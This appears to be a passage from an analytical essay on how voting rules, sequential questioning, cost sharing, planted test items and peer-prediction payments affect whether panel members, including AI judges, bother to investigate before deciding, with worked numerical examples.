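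Letting models see each other's choices may make free-riding worse. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), models played a game in which contributions benefited the whole group, and seeing what others gave mainly led them to give less. When the group also had to reach a minimum total, the same information sometimes helped them coordinate. Showing judges how much the other judges have investigated could have either effect.

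*The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) does include a price for information, but its players are simulated strategies, not language models. Each group needs a certain number of contributors to avoid a loss, and a player can pay to learn that number. As with a vote, a contribution affects the outcome only if it is pivotal, and information is worth buying only if it might change what the player does. When buyers share what they learn, a second buyer adds nothing. Yet above a certain level of risk, buyers earn more on average than players who rely on others to buy, even after paying for the information. This is probably because a free-rider may end up in a group with no buyer.

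Free-riding for strategic reasons also requires a judge to estimate what a signal is worth. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with 42 people in a game based on Battleship and found that many models struggled to ask informative questions. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which a model calculates this worth explicitly and asks a user a question only if the expected benefit exceeds the burden on the user. That work does not involve panels, but if a judge on a panel used the same calculation and counted only the benefit and burden to itself, it would have a reason to free-ride whenever the other judges were likely to investigate.

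## Rules and payments that make investigation worthwhile

A panel member investigates only if she expects to gain more than investigating costs her. An organiser who cannot see who has done the work can still influence that decision by choosing the voting rule, the order in which members report and who sits on the panel, or by paying for the work.

### How many votes to require

The number of votes needed to overturn the status quo affects how often each vote is pivotal. Persico proves that a rule requiring a large majority can be best only if each member's signal is accurate enough. This holds whatever the signals cost and however the members weigh wrongly overturning the status quo against wrongly keeping it. *Consensus and the Accuracy of Signals* (Persico, 2000), an earlier version of the paper, adds that the result also holds when members differ from one another.

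A calculation for juries shows where such a condition comes from. Suppose twelve jurors must agree unanimously to convict, and that this rule makes the best use of twelve signals. A jury of fourteen that convicts on thirteen votes requires the same lead of twelve, so its rule is also the best one for its size, and it has more evidence. A juror on the jury of twelve is pivotal if all eleven others vote to convict. On the jury of fourteen, she is pivotal if exactly twelve of the thirteen others do. Her gain from listening therefore changes by a factor of

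13 × s(1 − s).

If s is 0.8, the factor is 2.08, so jurors on the larger jury have about twice as much reason to listen. The factor falls below 1 only when s exceeds about 0.916. If each juror is right less often than that, unanimity among twelve cannot be the best arrangement, because the larger jury would have more evidence and more attentive members. For a jury of six, the threshold is 0.827.

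Changing the required number of votes costs nothing, but it has a limited effect. According to *Information Acquisition in Committees*, the best voting rule in Persico's model is the one a statistician would choose for combining the members' signals. To get members to investigate more, the organiser has to consider rules that combine the signals less well.

### Deliberately misusing the evidence

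Dino Gerardi and Leeat Yariv study such rules in *Information Acquisition in Committees* (2008). In their model, members decide simultaneously whether to buy one signal each, and nobody sees who has bought one. They then report to an organiser who shares their aims. She has announced in advance how likely she is to choose each answer for every possible combination of reports.

If the organiser always makes the best use of the reports, all n members investigate only if the last signal adds at least its cost, c, to the accuracy of the decision. This is because a member who doesn't investigate can report whichever signal leaves the decision to the others, and the panel then decides as well as the best panel of n − 1. For the reviewers who know that 70% of submissions are sound, for example, a third reading adds only 0.007 to accuracy, so three reviewers will not all read at a cost of 0.03.

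Suppose no fourth reviewer is available. The efficient rule for three is to reject a submission only if all three signals favour rejection. The organiser can get all three to read if she also rejects 14.5% of the submissions with two signals against them and one in favour. Under this rule, if a reviewer votes to reject without reading and only one colleague has found a problem, her vote may lead to the rejection of work that is very likely sound.

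These rejections are mistakes slightly more often than not, and they reduce accuracy from 0.763 to 0.760. That is still better than the 0.756 the panel achieves when only two reviewers read. Gerardi and Yariv prove that the best procedure wastes evidence in this way whenever the cost of a signal is low enough and there are more potential members than the efficient rule can motivate. Their proof also assumes that the evidence can never leave the organiser exactly undecided.

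An even prior with two equally harmful errors does not meet that condition, and the remedy can then be useless. For example, under majority rule, five reviewers with s = 2/3 and a cost of 0.05 gain slightly too little from reading for all of them to do it. Any departure from majority rule would reduce that gain, so no way of counting their reports will get all five to read.

The best distortion depends on how accurate the signals are. If they are very accurate, the organiser should decide against the evidence when it is almost evenly split, which seldom happens. If they are so weak that only unanimous reports of guilt would justify a conviction, and listening costs slightly too much for jurors to do it under the efficient rule, she should sometimes convict a defendant whom every juror reports to be innocent. A juror who says "innocent" without having listened then risks causing a wrongful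 conviction.

A court seems unlikely to adopt this rule, and even a journal editor would struggle to keep to the milder one, because once the reports are in, she would do better to follow them. Reviewers who expect her to do so will stop reading. Gerardi and Yariv also assume that the organiser ignores the members' costs. In the example, the third reading costs 0.03 and raises accuracy by 0.004, so it is worthwhile only if at least eight people benefit from a correct decision.

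These rules and payments are necessary only because the organiser can't see who has investigated. If she could, she could threaten to decide against the evidence whenever any member had not investigated. With enough members, that threat would make everyone investigate at any cost below the full value of a correct decision, and she would never have to carry it out.

### Asking one member at a time

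The organiser can also avoid collecting evidence she turns out not to need. In *Optimal voting schemes with costly information acquisition* (2009), Gershkov and Szentes prove that the best possible procedure is to pick members at random, one at a time, and ask each to investigate and report. The organiser does not tell them their place in the sequence or what others have reported.

In an example with three reviewers, an even prior and s = 2/3, the organiser stops if the first two reports agree and otherwise asks the third reviewer. The decision is the same as under majority rule with three readings, so accuracy is still 0.741, but the average number of readings falls from 3 to 2.44.

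Each reviewer also has more reason to read when the requests are sequential. When all three vote at once, reading is worth 0.074 to each. In the sequence, a reviewer whose work would be superfluous may never receive a request, so one who does receive it can infer that her report is more likely to matter. Reading is then worth 0.091 to her, and the procedure works even if reading costs 0.08, a cost at which three simultaneous voters would not all read.

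At that cost, reviewers must not know their place in the order. A reviewer who knew she was first or second would gain only 0.074 from investigating and would skip it, while one who knew she was third would gain 0.167. When the order is hidden, each reviewer's expected gain is an average of these two values.

Among procedures that always follow the evidence, the best one stops when the evidence is strong enough, and the required strength falls with each report. In the example, the odds must reach 4 to 1 after two reports but only 2 to 1 after three. Gershkov and Szentes find that no procedure does better than this one if signals are imprecise enough. If investigating is cheap enough, however, it is again better to ignore some of the evidence. Gerardi and Yariv point out that this analysis covers only cases in which the organiser is indifferent between the two answers at the start.

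The procedure takes time and requires evidence that members can examine separately. A court cannot hold the trial again for each juror.

### Members with opposed preferences

In the models so far, members agree about how bad each mistake would be. *Heterogeneity and Unanimity* (Zhao 2018) models members who disagree. They all want the right decision, but some worry more about wrongly accepting a proposal and others about wrongly rejecting it. Each can buy evidence of any precision at a constant price per unit, and everyone sees all the evidence before the vote.

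Because the members all see the same evidence, the voting rule in effect makes one member decisive. The others cannot outvote her, but they can change her mind with strong enough evidence. Besides wanting to avoid errors, a member whose preferences oppose hers therefore has a reason to investigate that like-minded members lack, which is to persuade her.

For example, suppose the prior is even and the decisive member considers wrongly accepting a submission 7/3 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. The panel already has free evidence that would let an unbiased person decide correctly 84% of the time. By Zhao's formula, a colleague who cares only about wrongful rejections gains 2.4 times as much from slightly more precise evidence as one who shares the decisive member's view, and 5.8 times as much as one who cares only about wrongful acceptances.

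Zhao proves that making the other members more extreme, without changing the decisive member, never reduces the total evidence and may increase it. An organiser who can choose both the people and the rule should require unanimity to overturn the status quo. She should appoint one member who moderately favours the status quo, who will be decisive, and fill the remaining seats with people extremely opposed to it, who will supply the evidence.

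Unanimity plays a different role here than in Persico's model. For a given set of members, one of the two unanimity rules (unanimity to accept or unanimity to reject) always produces the most evidence, but the other may produce the least.

The theorem requires the free evidence to be precise enough, since otherwise the value of further evidence might not decline steadily. It also depends heavily on everyone seeing what the opponents find. An opponent who could hide unwelcome results would be a much less useful investigator, as Che and Kartik found with their adviser. The opponents still free-ride on one another. When each additional unit of precision costs the same, several equally extreme members together collect no more evidence than one of them would alone.

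### One demanding member and an interested outsider

Sometimes an outsider with a stake in the decision, such as a lobbyist who wants a policy enacted whether or not it is good, can supply evidence. *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* proves that the panel should then leave the decision to its most demanding member, the one who would need to be most certain that the policy is good before enacting it without checking further.

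Suppose a policy has an even chance of being good. One member would enact it without further investigation if the probability that it is good were at least 0.8, and another only if it were at least 0.9. A lobbyist designs a public test that either proves the policy bad or raises the probability exactly to the level the decision-maker requires. Good policies always pass. If the first member decides, 25% of bad policies also pass, compared with 11% if the second does.

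The demanding member never investigates because the lobbyist gives her enough evidence to make it unnecessary. If he gave her less, she would investigate and might find something he doesn't want her to find. Her threshold is high partly because investigating would cost her little, so her ability to investigate affects how much evidence she receives even though she never uses it.

No other voting procedure enacts fewer bad policies, blocks fewer good ones or costs any member less. But this result requires the lobbyist to commit to publishing his findings whatever they are, and to be able to gather evidence at no cost to himself. The proof also assumes that the members and the lobbyist play the equilibrium he likes best. In other equilibria, members of an ordinary committee might investigate further after hearing from him, because each expects the others to do so.

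### Discussion before the vote

Discussion lets a panel use every signal its members have, but it also lets each member rely on her colleagues' work instead of investigating. The panel's size determines which effect is stronger.

When signals are equally strong and everyone is honest, discussion has the same effect as letting uninformed members abstain, because the panel follows the majority of real signals either way. By the earlier figures for a cost of 0.05, discussion therefore changes accuracy, compared with requiring everyone to vote, from 78.4% to 67.4% for five reviewers and from 50% to 67.0% for nine.

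In Koriyama and Szentes's model, where panel members also pool their evidence, the best panel size is bounded, but exceeding it does little harm. The students in Birmingham who saw one another's signals bought less of the costly information than those who did not, and still earned more.

Zhao notes that economists often expect differences in preferences to hinder discussion, because members with different aims may withhold what they know. If everyone can see the evidence, these differences instead give members another reason to investigate, which partly offsets free-riding. An organiser who wants both a panel with varied preferences and a useful discussion would therefore do well to insist on documents as well as opinions.

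### Sharing the cost

The people affected by a decision can share the cost of investigation instead of increasing its benefit. *Do we need a (large) committee?* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada, 2025) studies a population that appoints a panel from among its members and divides the panel's investigation costs equally. The best panel is small, and often a single person, if the population is large enough or the marginal cost satisfies a standard technical condition. A large panel may be best if a little information is cheap but the overall cost is high.

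An earlier version, *Appointed Learning for the Common Good* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada, 2020), gives exact results for costs of the form C(x) = ax^b, where x is again the amount by which a member's accuracy exceeds one half. If b is greater than 1 and at most 2, one member is more accurate than any larger panel. If b is greater than 2 and a is large enough, sufficiently large panels do better than one member.

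Suppose eleven people are affected by a decision and investigating costs C(x) = 4x². A single decision-maker who pays the full cost stops at x = 0.125 and is right 62.5% of the time. If all eleven share the cost equally, she pays only one eleventh of each increase, so she investigates until she is certain, which costs each person 0.09. On a panel of three that shares costs the same way, each member's vote is less likely to decide the outcome, so each investigates less and is right only 85% of the time. The panel's majority is right 93.9% of the time, and the total cost is almost 50% higher than for the single decision-maker with shared costs.

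With C(x) = 200x³, a single member is right 63.5% of the time, three members 63.9% and five members 64.9%. Certainty is far too expensive, but the first bit of effort costs little, so it helps to have more members each make a small effort.

Cost sharing works only if the population can verify what members spend on investigating. Records of hours or written reports may make this possible, but a member who can claim hours she did not work has no more reason to investigate than before.

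### The verifier's dilemma

Any scheme that gets people to check work can also change how much bad work there is to find. If authors fear detection, almost everything they submit is sound, and checking is no longer worthwhile. The verifier's dilemma can be modeled as a game between one author and one checker. An author who cheats gains G if the checker doesn't check and pays a penalty F if caught. Checking costs c and always reveals the truth. Accepting bad work costs the checker 1.

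| | Checker checks | Checker skips |
|---|---|---|
| Author is honest | Author 0, checker −c | Author 0, checker 0 |
| Author cheats | Author −F, checker −c | Author G, checker −1 |

If the checker always checks, the author is honest, so the checker would rather skip. If she always skips, the author cheats, and she would rather check. As long as c is between 0 and 1, the only equilibrium is therefore a mixed one, in which each side is indifferent:

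1. The author cheats with probability x. Checking costs the checker c, and skipping costs her x on average, so x = c.
2. The checker checks with probability y. Cheating gains the author (1 − y)G − yF on average, and honesty gains him nothing, so y = G/(G + F).

With c = 0.05, G = 1 and F = 4, the author cheats 5% of the time and the checker checks 20% of the time, so 4% of all submissions are bad and go undetected. Raising the penalty F to 19 leaves cheating at 5% but reduces checking to 5%, so undetected cheating rises to 4.75% of submissions.

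More checkers do not help either. Suppose three people can each check the work, and one check is enough to protect them all. The author is indifferent only if the chance that at least one of them checks is still 20%. Each checker now relies partly on the other two, so cheating has to rise to 5.8% before checking is worthwhile, and 4.6% of submissions are bad and undetected.

Cheating falls if checking costs less or catching a cheat is worth more. In the game with one checker, a bounty of 1 for each cheat caught cuts the cheating rate from 5% to 2.5%. But the bounty cannot eliminate cheating, because the checker would have nothing to earn if nobody cheated.

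### Planted errors

An organiser can break this link by planting items whose correct answers she already knows and which members cannot tell from real ones. Members then always have something to find, however honest the authors are.

Suppose one item in ten is planted, and a reviewer wins a stake R if her verdict on a planted item is right and loses R if it is wrong. With s = 2/3, she earns on average R/3 per planted item by reading and nothing by guessing. Averaged over all items, reading earns her an extra R/30, so a stake of 1.5 would cover a reading cost of 0.05 even if she cared nothing about the panel's decisions.

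Half of the planted items should be sound. If all of them were unsound, a member could win every stake by rejecting everything. The organiser also has to make planted items hard to tell from real ones, since members who recognise them will read those and skip the rest. Reviewing planted items takes up members' time, although nobody needs a decision on them.

Stakes on individual verdicts also put honest members at risk, since a reviewer who reads every planted item carefully still loses the stake one time in three. In *Appointed learning for the common good*, Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada (2022) object to paying people by how they voted, both because of this risk and because someone would have to know each person's vote.

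### Paying for agreement

If the organiser has no items with known answers, she can compare members' reports with each other. The simplest scheme pays a reviewer whenever she agrees with a colleague or with the majority. But reviewers can then all collect the full payment by always giving the same answer, and if 70% of submissions are sound, "accept" is the obvious choice.

Paying a reviewer for agreement fails even if all her colleagues read and report honestly. With a prior of π = 0.7 and signal accuracy of s = 2/3, she agrees with a given colleague 55.6% of the time if she reads and reports honestly, and 56.7% of the time if she accepts everything unread. Comparing her with the majority of a very large honest panel widens the gap. That majority is almost always right, so she agrees with it 66.7% of the time if she reports her signal and 70% of the time if she accepts everything unread.

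Peer prediction is the name for payment schemes that try to correct this by rewarding a more informative relationship between reports. One version pays R when two reviewers agree on the same submission and deducts R when the first reviewer's report on one submission matches the second's report on a different one. A reviewer who accepts everything agrees equally often in both comparisons and earns nothing on average. Honest readers agree more often about the same submission, and the difference is

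8q² × π(1 − π).

For π = 0.7 and s = 2/3, this difference is 0.047, so a payment of about 1.07 covers a reading cost of 0.05. If 99% of submissions are sound, the difference falls to 0.002 and the payment has to be almost 23. Peer prediction therefore becomes expensive when nearly all submissions are sound, which is the situation that produces the verifier's dilemma. Planted errors avoid this problem because the organiser decides how many unsound submissions to plant.

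Peer prediction also pays for shared mistakes. Suppose half of submissions are sound and every reviewer copies the verdict of the same free summary. Reviewers then always agree when judging the same submission and agree half the time when judging different ones, a difference of 0.5. For honest readers, the difference is only 0.056. Because payment is proportional to this difference, the scheme pays about nine times as much for copying as for reading, whether or not the summary is right. This would be a serious weakness on a panel of AI judges, which often make the same mistakes.

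Gersbach and colleagues consider a scheme in which every member receives the same payment or pays the same fine, depending only on the vote margin. Suppose three members have the cost function C(x) = 4x², and each pays a fine of 4 if the vote is split. If two of them are certain of the truth, the third does best to become certain too. All three then vote correctly and nobody pays the fine. The panel needs at least three members because the scheme relies on comparing votes.

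The members could also avoid the fine by all voting for A without investigating. Gersbach and colleagues exclude this by assuming that an uninformed member votes at random, arguing that anonymous voters would find it hard to collude. They report that their results extend to uneven priors. But an uneven prior gives members an obvious answer to agree on without communicating, which makes the assumption harder to accept.

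Payments also affect how many members to hire. Teshima (2024), in *Delegating Decisions to Independent Committees*, finds that if the organiser has no initial preference between the answers, the best panel size rises and then falls as signals become more accurate.

### Two remedies for the same five reviewers

In a panel of five with an even prior, s = 2/3 and a reading cost of 0.06, each member reads 30% of the time if voting is simultaneous and those who have not read abstain. The panel is then right 65.1% of the time. If everyone must vote, each member reads 43% of the time, but the panel's accuracy falls to 63.1%.

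The organiser could ask the reviewers one at a time in a secret random order, requiring each to report A or B, and stop when three reports agree. Reading is worth 0.062 to a reviewer who is asked, slightly more than it costs, so everyone who is asked reads. If some of the others skipped the reading, it would be worth even more to her.

She could instead keep the simultaneous vote and plant one item in ten. With a stake of 0.5, all five reading is an equilibrium, but so is each reading only 40% of the time, because a reviewer whose colleagues often skip is less likely to find her own signal useful. With a stake of 1, the only symmetric equilibrium is for all five to read. There is still an asymmetric equilibrium in which three read and two abstain, because a fourth signal adds nothing to the panel's accuracy. Reading is worthwhile whatever the others do only if the stake is more than 1.8.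 The table shows the results per real submission with a stake of 1, when all five read both planted and real items. The last column is the value of a correct decision to all five reviewers, minus their reading costs and excluding payments.

| | Accuracy | Average number of readings | Cost of reading | Paid to reviewers | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous vote with abstention | 0.651 | 1.5 | 0.09 | 0 | 3.16 |
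| Secret random order | 0.790 | 4.0 | 0.24 | 0 | 3.71 |
| Planted items | 0.790 | 5.6 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 3.62 |

Both remedies make the panel as accurate as it would be if signals were free. The secret order does so with fewer readings and no payments. It stops working if a reviewer learns that she is among the first three, since reading is then worth only 0.049 to her. It also fails if reading costs more than 0.062, whereas an organiser using planted items can raise the stake.
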